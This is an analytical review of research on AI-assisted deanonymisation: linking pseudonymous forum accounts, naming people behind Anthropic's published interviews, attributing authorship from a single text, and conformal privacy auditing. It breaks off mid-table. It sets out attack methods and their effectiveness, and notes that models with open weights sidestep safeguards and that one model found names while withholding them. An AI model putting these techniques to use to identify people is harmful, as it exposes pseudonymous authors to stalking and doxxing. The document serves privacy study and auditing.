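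- **Hacker News and LinkedIn:** They found 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn page from their profile on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The attacker had to find each person's account among about 89,000.
- **Reddit film forums:** They took 9,781 users and treated each one's posts in the largest film forum and in five smaller ones as two separate accounts. The attacker saw only the users' opinions of films, and every user had mentioned at least one film on both sides.
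- **Reddit over time:** They split the comments of 5,000 users into an earlier and a later account, with a gap of a year between them. The candidate pool contained the 5,000 later accounts and another 5,000 from other people.

In the main tests, the right account was always in the pool. The table gives recall, the share of people the attacker correctly found, at two levels of precision.

| Data set | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
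|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | Classical (adapted from Netflix) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| | Search, reasoning and stated confidence | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | Search, reasoning and stated confidence | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit over time | Classical (adapted from Netflix) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| | Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
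| | Search, reasoning and pairwise ranking | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Language models clearly made a large difference, but the figures for 99% precision are fragile. A recall of 45.1% means the attacker found about 445 of the 987 people. At 99% precision, only four or five guesses were wrong, so a few more or fewer confident mistakes could have changed the threshold and the recall considerably. Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0% for the same pool and precision in a separate analysis of pool size, and they do not explain the difference. They also chose each threshold using the cases they scored, whereas a real attacker would have to choose it in advance.

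The classical method is also a weak baseline because it ignores writing style. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) matched anonymous texts to as many as 100,000 authors by style alone. According to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a post about that research, abstaining in doubtful cases raised precision from 20% to over 80%, and the method still identified 10% of the authors. The results aren't directly comparable because the data were different, but they show that some identification at this scale was possible long before language models.

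### The more people reveal, the easier they are to find

In the film forums, recall depended strongly on how many films a user had mentioned on both sides.

| Films mentioned on both sides | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The 241 users with ten or more shared films made up 2.5% of all users but about 14% of those the attacker found at 90% precision. They had probably also written more about each film, so the number of films may not fully explain why the attacker found them more often.

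This is close to a risk estimate an author could use. Someone with two film accounts could count the films mentioned in both and look up the corresponding recall. But the estimate would apply only to this attacker and a pool of this size, and only if the attacker already had both accounts in the data.

The precision figures may not hold for each row. The rows' recall figures, weighted by number of users, average to the overall recall of 8.5%, which suggests that one threshold applied to everyone. If so, the 90% precision is for all users together, and matches based on a single shared film may be less reliable.

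### Larger candidate pools

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller random pools of Hacker News accounts. The table gives recall at 90% precision.

| Accounts in the pool | Search and reasoning | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. They can push the right account off the shortlist or produce convincing wrong matches that force the attacker to raise the threshold. As the pool grew 89-fold, recall fell by 13 percentage points with reasoning and by 21 points with search alone.

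The researchers then fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of pool size. The line predicts a recall of 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. In a blog post, Lermen and colleagues conclude that with enough computing power these methods would already scale to entire platforms.

The measurements support this only loosely. With two smaller pools included, recall fell by 8 points from 10 accounts to 100, by 14 from 100 to 1,000, by 5 from 1,000 to 10,000, and by 8 from 10,000 to 89,000. The prediction therefore depends on which pools are used to fit the line. A line fitted only to the four pools in the table would give 49% for a million accounts and 35% for 100 million.

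A straight line also can't hold for every pool size, since the one for embedding search falls below zero at about 7 million accounts. The scaling law of Rocher and colleagues instead predicts a curve whose shape depends on how many people have very rare descriptions. The kind of people in the larger pool matters too. Adding a million software engineers to the Hacker News accounts would create many more lookalikes than adding a million people from all walks of life.

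The concern about small pools is older than language models. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that earlier methods had accurately matched people's profiles across networks, but that researchers had tested them only on sampled data sets.

### Three measures of confidence

The simplest confidence measure, like the one in the Netflix attack, is the gap in similarity between the two closest candidate accounts. It did much worse than the alternatives. The similarity of the closest candidate is no better a guide. In the test of Reddit accounts over time, Lermen and colleagues took 5,000 accounts with a match in the pool and 5,000 without one, and ranked them by how similar their closest candidate was. The ranking separated the two groups barely better than a random order would. Embeddings can produce a good shortlist, but they are a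 poor way to tell whether the right person is on it. One likely reason is that a person with common interests closely resembles many strangers.

A language model can also give its confidence in a match as a number, as in the LinkedIn and film tests. But models tend to repeat the same few numbers. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, to half of its answers across 12 sets of questions. If many matches score 0.9, an attacker can't tell from the scores which is the best.

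The remaining option is to show a model two proposed matches at a time and ask which is more plausible. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games, turns these answers into a rating for each match. If two matches have ratings s₁ and s₂, the chance that the model prefers the first is

s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

A match with a rating of 3 should therefore beat one with a rating of 1 three times out of four. A program searches for the ratings that best fit all the results. Lermen and colleagues ran 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each, pairing matches with similar ratings. This took roughly 37,500 comparisons, while comparing every pair among 5,000 matches would have taken 12.5 million.

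These ratings contain no information about how many matches are right. Multiplying them all by ten would not change any predicted result, and one match would still rank first even if every proposed match were wrong.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of ordinary quiz questions, asking each model to compare its confidence on pairs of questions. They measured accuracy on the answers a model was most confident about, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. Comparing pairs improved this measure by 3.5% on average over asking the model for a numerical confidence score.

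The evidence for pairwise ranking in account linking is mixed. For Reddit accounts over time, it nearly doubled recall at 99% precision, from 20.3% to 38.4%, but the comparison was with the weak similarity score. In the film forums, its recall was only 0.7%, compared with about 3% for stated confidence. However, the stated confidence came from a much stronger model than the pairwise comparisons did, so it's unclear which method is better with the same model. Pairwise ranking also needs a large batch of targets, which a stalker looking for one person doesn't have.

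### A threshold needs only a ranking

Suppose an attacker proposes matches for 400 accounts, each with a true match in the pool. The table sorts these hypothetical proposed matches into four groups of 100, from most to least plausible.

| Right matches in the group | Stated confidence | Bradley-Terry rating | Precision if the attacker stops here | Recall if the attacker stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
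| 99 | 80% | 40 | 99% | 25% |
| 90 | 70% | 12 | 94.5% | 47% |
| 60 | 65% | 3 | 83% | 62% |
| 20 | 60% | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |

An attacker who wants 99% precision would act only on the top group. A threshold of 75% on the stated confidence selects exactly those matches, and so does a threshold of 20 on the rating. The stated confidence is far too low for the best matches and far too high for the worst, and the ratings aren't probabilities. Both thresholds still work because the two scores put the groups in the same order.

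*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes the same point about image classifiers. To limit errors to 5%, for example, a developer can choose a cut-off using cases with known answers and apply it to new ones, without calibrating the scores. Calibration wouldn't improve the selection either. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a correction that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't fix ranking errors.

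High precision at a chosen threshold does not show that the confidence scores are calibrated. Someone who sees only one match, with a stated confidence of 60%, would think it is probably right, although four in five such matches are wrong. The threshold also keeps its precision only if new cases resemble the ones used to choose it.

### When most accounts have no match

New cases may differ most in how many of them have a match at all. An attacker with a list of LinkedIn profiles doesn't know which of those people have a Hacker News account. Lermen and colleagues write π for the share of targets with a match in the pool, and calculate precision from three other rates:

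precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker picks the wrong account. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker picks any account.

Suppose an attacker has a recall of 45%, picks the wrong account for 0.45% of people who have a match, and picks an account for 0.5% of people who have none. The table shows the results for 100,000 targets.

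| Targets with a match | Right links | Wrong links, target has a match | Wrong links, target has no match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 450 | 0 | 99% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 45 | 450 | 90% |
| 1% | 450 | 5 | 495 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 0 | 500 | 8% |

The attacker's method, threshold and recall are the same in every row, but the probability that a link is correct falls from 99% when everyone has a match to 47% when one person in a hundred does. Match confidence calibrated on one group of targets can therefore be far too high for another.

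The author's own risk is different, because authors know whether they have a second account. If they do, and it is in the pool, this attacker has a 45% chance of finding it, on average, in every row. Lower precision helps them only by giving the attacker more reason to doubt the link.

Lermen and colleagues used the formula to test weaker versions of their attack on the Reddit accounts over time, adding 5,000 targets without a match. They report that recall at 90% precision stays at 9% or more even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, and conclude that such attacks work even when almost no targets have one.

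The test is too small to establish this. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match and the attacker would find nine of them. To reach 90% precision, the attacker could make only one wrong link among the other 999,900 people. The researchers measured wrong links on 5,000 people, so the result must come from a threshold at which none of them was wrongly linked. But zero wrong links in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, the attacker would make about 600 wrong links along with the nine right ones, and precision would be 1.5%.

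### People who link their own accounts

The 987 people in the LinkedIn test had chosen to connect their forum account to their real name, so they had little reason to avoid mentioning their employer or city. Removing direct identifiers afterwards leaves those details in place. People who want to stay anonymous are probably more careful, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may therefore be lower for other users.

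Splitting one account in two avoids this selection, because the users needn't have linked anything, but it creates a different bias. The same person wrote both halves under one name and had no reason to keep them apart. Someone with a secret second account may avoid topics they discuss in their first account, or change details.

Lermen and colleagues argue that their rate of wrong guesses should also apply to people outside their test, since a well-calibrated attacker should be no more likely to guess wrongly about an average profile than about one in the test. A guess would then probably be right in any setting. The argument is somewhat convincing, because a careful author leaves fewer clues, and a model that sees fewer clues should be less confident and abstain more often.

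But precision can change even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same. In one row of the previous table, 10% of targets have a match. If these people are more careful and recall falls from 45% to 10%, the right links fall from 4,500 to 1,000. The wrong links stay at 495, so precision falls from 90% to 67%.

The argument also assumes a well-calibrated attacker, but the tests showed only that the scores rank matches well enough for a threshold. Every target in the LinkedIn and film tests had a match, so those tests did not measure how often the attacker picks an account for someone who has none. A lookalike that would usually rank below the true match may be the best candidate when there is no true match. Narayanan and Shmatikov's test, in which they deleted the right record and searched again, would measure this error directly.

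Lermen and colleagues built an agent to search the web for the people behind forum accounts, and its results give limited evidence on whether a rate of wrong guesses measured on one group holds for another. The agent named the wrong person for 25 of 338 Hacker News users (7%), 5 of 25 academics on Reddit (20%) and 1 of 36 Reddit users discussing their careers (3%). The Reddit groups are small and the agent had no adjustable threshold, but its rate of wrong guesses clearly differed between groups.

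## Naming the person behind a single text

An attacker with a single interview, review or comment lacks the many posts and fixed pool of candidates available when linking accounts, and must find the person's name on the open web or in what a language model has memorized.

### The same interviews, from 25% to 3.4%

On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by its software, about how people use AI at work. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic had redacted some details, but the scientists had been asked to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result, and such a description can resemble the summary of a paper.

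Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to select the interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, leaving 24. An AI agent then searched the web for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. It gave seven matches a "very high" rating, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the interviews with the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to a small group.

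Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers rejected two of the names because the interviews contradicted the person's academic profile, which left nine.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) tried to name the person behind each of the 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of these pointed to Anthropic's own data set and three to a business. For interviews that led to a named person, Wen and Li ran the search up to four times and kept the match only if the same name came up in at least three runs. Forty-three interviews passed.

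| Study | Interviews matched | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 9 | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 27% |
| Li | 6 | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 9 | All 125 scientists | 7.2% |
| Li | 6 | All 125 scientists | 4.8% |
| Wen and Li | 43 | All 1,250 interviews | 3.4% |

The three studies used different attackers and different rules for accepting a match, but most of the drop from 25% to 3.4% comes from the choice of denominator. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews that mentioned a publication but 4.8% of all the interviews with scientists.

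Both percentages are correct but apply to different people. A reasonable starting estimate is 25% for a scientist who knows she described a published project, while 3.4% is the better guess for a participant about whom we know nothing. An estimator calibrated for Li's attack would assign an average risk of 25% to the 24 selected interviews and zero to the other 101, since Li did not try to match them.

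The numerator also depends on how re-identification is defined. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) searched the same 1,250 interviews and counted 53 as re-identifiable. They counted it as a success if they could narrow an interviewee's identity to a small group, such as one paper's coauthors.

None of these researchers could verify a name, because the data set does not include the participants' identities. They had to rely on how well a match fitted or how often it recurred. Some of the 43 matches may be wrong, and a better attacker might have identified other participants, so 43 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people could be identified.

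When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It said it had advised those who wanted anonymity not to share identifying information, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants therefore had to recognise for themselves what identifies them, which people did poorly in the test with SynthPAI comments described earlier.

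### Invented interviews about real people

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews about real people, so that the identity behind each text would be known. They started with r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and take questions, and collected facts from the web pages these people had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview for each person about using AI at work. They instructed it to hint at direct identifiers without stating them, and reviewers redacted any that remained. About half of the collected facts appeared in the interviews in some form. People who tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 of Anthropic's were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

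Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each combining a model and a reasoning setting, with or without web search. They removed search results from r/IAmA itself. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used models with public weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which an attacker could run without a company's safeguards.

The scoring is somewhat generous. An interview counts as solved if any name a model proposes is right, and the name-matching rule is loose enough to accept "Michael Green" for "Michael Brown". The people are also unusually easy to find. All of them had linked to web pages about themselves, and 57% were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. Wen and Li warn against treating the results as a measure of the risk for the general population.

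Three models with public weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named 15 to 28% of the people without web search. They must have learned enough about these people in training to identify them. Memorised information also helped when search was available. In 184 of the interviews where Kimi K3 named the person with search, it searched for the name before any result could have supplied it. When Wen and Li reran the interviews without search, Kimi K3 still named the person in 81% of these 184, compared with only 25% of those where the name had first appeared in the search results.

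Taking a web page down therefore protects some people much more than others. It may stop an attacker who would have found the name there, but not one using a model that can already identify the person without the page.

### What "High" confidence means

The models labelled each proposed name with a confidence level. In six configurations, keeping only names labelled "High" or "Very High" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could therefore get a short list of mostly correct names without checking any of them.

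Part of this rise is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the names the filter removed were second and third guesses for the same interview. A model could propose several names for one interview, and at most one of them could be right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash proposed 2,087 names for 822 interviews, so its precision could not have exceeded 39% even if it had identified everyone.

The filter also removed most of the correct answers from some models, keeping between 17% and 92% of them depending on the configuration. With search, Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 39% of the interviews, and more than 90% of those answers were right. An attacker who sees such an answer should therefore be over 90% sure of it, but before the search, the chance that an interviewee would be confidently and correctly identified was below 40%.

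The labels did not mean the same thing in every model, or even in one model with and without search:

| Model | Access to search | Label | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Very High | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | High | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | Yes | Very High | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | No | Very High | 55% |

Accuracy at "High" and "Very High" differed by only 7 to 22 percentage points in the six configurations where the filter worked well, but by 53 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who learned on another model that "High" means about 90% accuracy would be wrong more than half the time if they trusted a "High" rating from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

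Without search, Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 12% of interviews, down from 39%, while its precision hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4 Flash proposed far fewer names, 440 instead of 2,087, but expressed more confidence in them, labelling 60% "High" or "Very High", up from 15%.

A table of past results could turn each label into a probability, but only for one model in one setting, and even that probability might not hold for a different group of people. With all configurations pooled, 90% of the confident answers were right for professors and 48% for actors, so a probability that is right for the whole set would be too low for professors and too high for actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, field and publications usually point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

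### After masking the names

Wen and Li tested whether masking would protect people whom the models had already identified. They chose 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had solved, including both hard and easy ones, and ran Presidio, one of the masking tools in RAT-Bench, over the text.

At least one attacker still named the right person in 122 of the 143 interviews (85.3%). Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so either no other model solved an interview that Kimi K3 missed, or the figure is Kimi K3's alone and the share that at least one attacker solved is higher. Average accuracy across the 12 configurations fell from 75% to 62%.

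The 85% applies only to the 506 interviews, out of 822, that at least one configuration had solved before masking. Reviewers had already redacted the direct identifiers, so the masking tool had little to remove and changed only 0.42% of the characters.

The result for real interviews is similar. After Presidio had masked the 53 interviews that Li, Wen and Li had counted as re-identifiable, one attacker still identified 26 of them, another 27 and the third 40. A role, a project and a time period can together identify a person even when the text contains no names.

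Replacing the revealing details with false ones worked better than masking them and cut average accuracy on the 143 interviews to 34%. But some models detected that the details contradicted each other, treated the false ones as transcript errors, and still named the right person.

A model may also find the right person without naming them. When instructed to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the interviewee in none of the 143 interviews, but its searches had still turned up the right name for 62% of them. An auditor would be wrong to treat the lack of a name as evidence that a text is safe.

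### Recognising a writer from one text

GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the AgentDoxx interviews, so they contain facts about a person but not that person's writing style. Researchers have long known that a text can reveal who wrote it. The 2012 study of 100,000 authors described earlier matched texts by style, but it needed samples of each candidate's writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2003 Hill and Provost identified who wrote scientific papers 40 to 45% of the time from the citations alone.

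Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, no list of candidates and no writing samples. The 18,677 texts came from six sources:

- **Conference reviews:** 15,136 anonymous reviews written for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had access to both.
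- **Contributed reviews:** 398 reviews that six researchers had written for other conferences and workshops.
- **Journal reviews:** 1,559 signed reviews from journals that publish them.
- **Papers:** 120 new papers on language technology, where naming any of the authors counted as correct.
- **Stories:** 206 short stories and excerpts from novels.
- **Reddit comments:** 1,258 comments of at least 200 words, where the model had to give the exact username.

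The last four kinds of text appeared online after September 22, 2026, so most of the models could not have seen them in training. The table shows the share of texts for which each model named the author.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
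| Contributed reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Journal reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Fable 5.2 named almost twice as many of the Reddit users as Opus 5.5 did, even though the two models came out less than two months apart, so a risk estimate based on one model can be out of date within weeks.

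A detector labelled about half of the journal reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the rest, so the overall rate is lower than it would be if people had written all the reviews.

A list of candidates makes the task much easier. ICML publishes the names of most of its reviewers, and giving Fable 5.2 that list raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 conference reviews from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the model correctly named about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on it.

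### Who the models recognise

Conference reviewers are researchers who have published, often many times, so the 55% is weak evidence about people who have not. Reddit users vary more, and the table groups their comments by how many posts and comments the user had written in the same forum over an earlier 12-month period.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
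|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The 69% applies to 165 comments by very active users. The rate for all the comments was 31%. Very active users also contributed more comments to the test, and the rate falls to 24% if every user counts equally.

Even 24% is probably too high for Reddit as a whole. Most comments there are much shorter than 200 words, and the researchers chose forums where people write at length. Accuracy across these forums ranged from 79% in one about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology.

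The users wrote under their usual names, often as forum regulars, as with the split Reddit accounts in the linking tests. Someone with a secret second account would probably be harder to recognise.

### Style, subject or memory

A model that names the author of a text may have recognised the style, the subject or both. Desai and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving Opus 5.5 only the subject. Given five keywords describing a paper, Opus 5.5 named one of its authors for 12% of 34 papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. So most of its success with papers came from linking subjects to the people who work on them.

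For reviews, however, Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself, but 2% of the time from only the title and abstract of the paper under review. The content of a review can still identify its author. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

The researchers also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise the style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the contributed reviews and from 17% to 10% on the Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on the papers. This suggests that wording matters a lot in reviews and very little in papers, although rewriting can also make some of the content less specific.

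They report no subject-only test for Reddit. One would have been useful, because a model could do fairly well in a small forum by always naming one of its most prolific members. Some of the rise in accuracy with activity could come from such guesses rather than from recognising anyone.

### Stated probabilities and repeated answers

In this test the models gave their confidence as a number, so we can compare it with how often they were right. The table combines the stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments.

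| Model | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Answers given 25% or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident. When it gave a name with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, though a reader would probably dismiss a name given with 30% confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was very overconfident, and 93% of its answers at or above the same threshold were wrong. As with the labels in AgentDoxx, an attacker needs to know how a particular model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy.

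Average confidence is not enough to judge calibration. Opus 5.5's average confidence of 14.9% was close to its accuracy of 16.9%, but about three quarters of its answers with at least 25% confidence were right, compared with only about 4% of the others.

Desai and colleagues also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, which gives a rough check on Wen and Li's rule for Anthropic's interviews that a name had to come up repeatedly. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs for 404 comments and was right for 310 of them (77%). A model can therefore give the same wrong answer every time, although Wen and Li's repeated answers were probably more reliable because their agents could search the web.

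### Familiarity as a forecast

All these confidence figures come after the attack. Desai and colleagues also found a measure that an author could check beforehand. They gave a model only a name or username, asked it twice to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged the two ratings. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 then named the author of a text, for average ratings of at least 1.5 and for lower ones.

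| Texts | Rated 1.5 or higher | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 56% (40 of 71) | 1% (1 of 135) |
| Journal reviews | 29% (161 of 547) | 2% (22 of 890) |
| Reddit comments | 44% (173 of 397) | 4% (35 of 840) |

Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings were a better predictor of which Reddit accounts it identified than the number of earlier posts. In pairs of one account it identified and one it did not, it had rated the identified account as more familiar 89% of the time. The identified account had more earlier posts 78% of the time.

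A low rating is less reassuring with some other models. Gemini 4 Argon gave most Reddit accounts a low rating and named the user for only 6% of the comments from those accounts. But those accounts had so many comments in total that they produced 70 of its 126 correct answers, and someone who relied on the rating would have missed more than half of the people it identified.

The forecast also depends on how much reasoning the model does. For 19 accounts that Fable 5.2 had little knowledge of, accuracy rose from 8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. For accounts it had extensive knowledge of, accuracy was close to 90% at every setting.

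### What a count of matching people misses

Suppose someone writes 300 words under a pseudonym about why a compiler rejects a piece of C++ code. BRANCH would look for facts about the writer that could be used to count matching people, and might find only that the writer programs in C++. If two million people do, k is two million, and a random guess at which of them wrote the text would almost certainly be wrong.

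Suppose a model has learned from thousands of this author's comments. The post's phrasing and technical opinions are four million times as likely if she wrote it as if a typical C++ programmer did. Before the model took them into account, the odds that she wrote the post were 1 to 2,000,000. Multiplying those odds by four million gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. Two million people still fit the stated facts, but they are no longer equally likely to be the author.

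An acquaintance who recognised the dry tone of the nurse's post from Eastmere would have the same kind of advantage. But anyone can give a text to a model, which may recognise the writing of many more people than the few whose writing an acquaintance knows.

The Reddit results show roughly how large the error is. Opus 5.5 named the user for 44% of the comments from accounts it knew. A stranger guessing once at random would do that well only if k were between two and three. For the other accounts the rate was 4%, which corresponds to a k of about 24. But many of these comments must have stated facts that fit thousands of people.

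In principle, k could account for style by counting only the people who fit the facts and would also write this way. But no survey counts people by how they write, and no one can look up how many would make the same argument about a compiler. Making a detail vaguer doesn't help much against this kind of recognition either. If the author changes "Norhaven" to "a big city", k rises, but her style and opinions stay the same.

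For someone who has published little, a count of matching people may still be a reasonable guide. But two people can write equally anonymous-looking posts and face very different risks because one of them has been writing online for ten years. An estimator given only the post can't detect that difference. The author knows how much she has written online, and she could ask a model what information it has about her usual username without showing it the post.

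## Conformal auditing: a candidate list with a stated chance of containing the author

A "High" confidence rating can mean different things in different models, so an attacker's certainty is a poor basis for a risk estimate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't rely on that certainty, replaces the single proposed name with a list of candidates. It uses texts with known authors to work out how long the lists must be to contain the right person in, say, 95% of cases. The share of lists that contain the right person is called coverage. An organisation about to publish medical notes or court records could treat a short list as a warning.

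### From known authors to a threshold

Suppose a forum has 100 posts whose authors it knows, and runs the same attack on each. It gives each post a score that is low if the attacker ranked the true author near the top and high otherwise. It then sets one post aside at random and sorts the other 99 scores. That post's score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so there is a 95% chance that it is no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99.

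That 95th score becomes the threshold. For a new post by an unknown author, the forum scores the post for each candidate as if that candidate had written it, and lists everyone whose score is at or below the threshold. The true author has a 95% chance of being on the list.

The threshold's rank among the calibration scores is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration texts (texts with known authors) and α is the accepted miss rate. For 95% coverage, the method needs at least 19 calibration texts. With fewer, the list must include every candidate to guarantee that coverage.

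The argument depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Posts drawn at random from the same collection meet this condition. Calibration posts from 2020 and a new post from 2026 may not, because by 2026 people may write about different things and attackers may know more.

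The guarantee doesn't require the attacker's probabilities to be accurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that it holds even if the scores are random noise. The lists are then useless, because each one is a random selection of about 95% of the pool.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the forum might have drawn. Nine in ten sets of 99 texts would have true coverage between about 91% and 98%, according to a formula given by Angelopoulos and Bates. They suggest using around 1,000 texts to keep this variation small.

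### Conformal Privacy Auditing

Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, apply the method to re-identification. The auditor first declares an attacker, which means stating the candidate pool, what the attacker knows about each candidate, and which tools the attacker uses. The attacker then gives every candidate a probability. A candidate's score is the total probability of everyone who is at least as likely to be the author, including that candidate:

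s(y) = sum of p(y′) over all candidates y′ with p(y′) ≥ p(y)

Suppose the threshold from 99 calibration texts is 0.90, and a new text has four candidates.

| Candidate | Attacker's probability | Score | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | No |

The list contains A and B. By the attacker's own figures, there is an 85% chance that one of them is the author. The 95% comes from the calibration texts and is the rate at which lists made this way contain the author.

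The score comes from *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) and is designed to give short lists for easy cases and long ones for hard cases. In this form, it can return an empty list when the attacker is especially sure. If the attacker gave A a probability of 0.93, for example, even A would be above the threshold and would be left out. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant that always keeps at least one candidate. Huang and colleagues measure leakage as one divided by the list's length, and they count an empty list as a list of one.

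For models that don't reveal probabilities, Huang and colleagues propose asking the model to pick a candidate several times and using each candidate's share of the picks instead. *API Is Enough* (2024) had already based conformal prediction for language models on repeated answers. It found that frequencies alone gave many answers the same score, so it added two finer measures of uncertainty.

Large candidate pools make this problem worse. Ten picks can include at most ten people, so everyone else gets a probability of 0 and a score of 1. If the picks miss the true author in more than 5% of the calibration texts, the threshold for 95% coverage is 1 and every list contains the whole pool.

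In the reported tests, the attacker was mostly a simple program that compares the words in a text with those in each candidate's profile and gives more weight to rare words. Language models only supplied extra search terms. The results therefore provide little evidence about attackers like the models that recognised authors from a single text.

### Court cases and what the attacker knows

The clearest results come from 1,268 European Court of Human Rights cases. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) had collected these cases and marked their direct and indirect identifiers for *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*. Huang and colleagues tested two releases at a target coverage of 95%, one of which protected indirect identifiers more strongly.

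| Release | What the attacker has | First guess right | Coverage | Median list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
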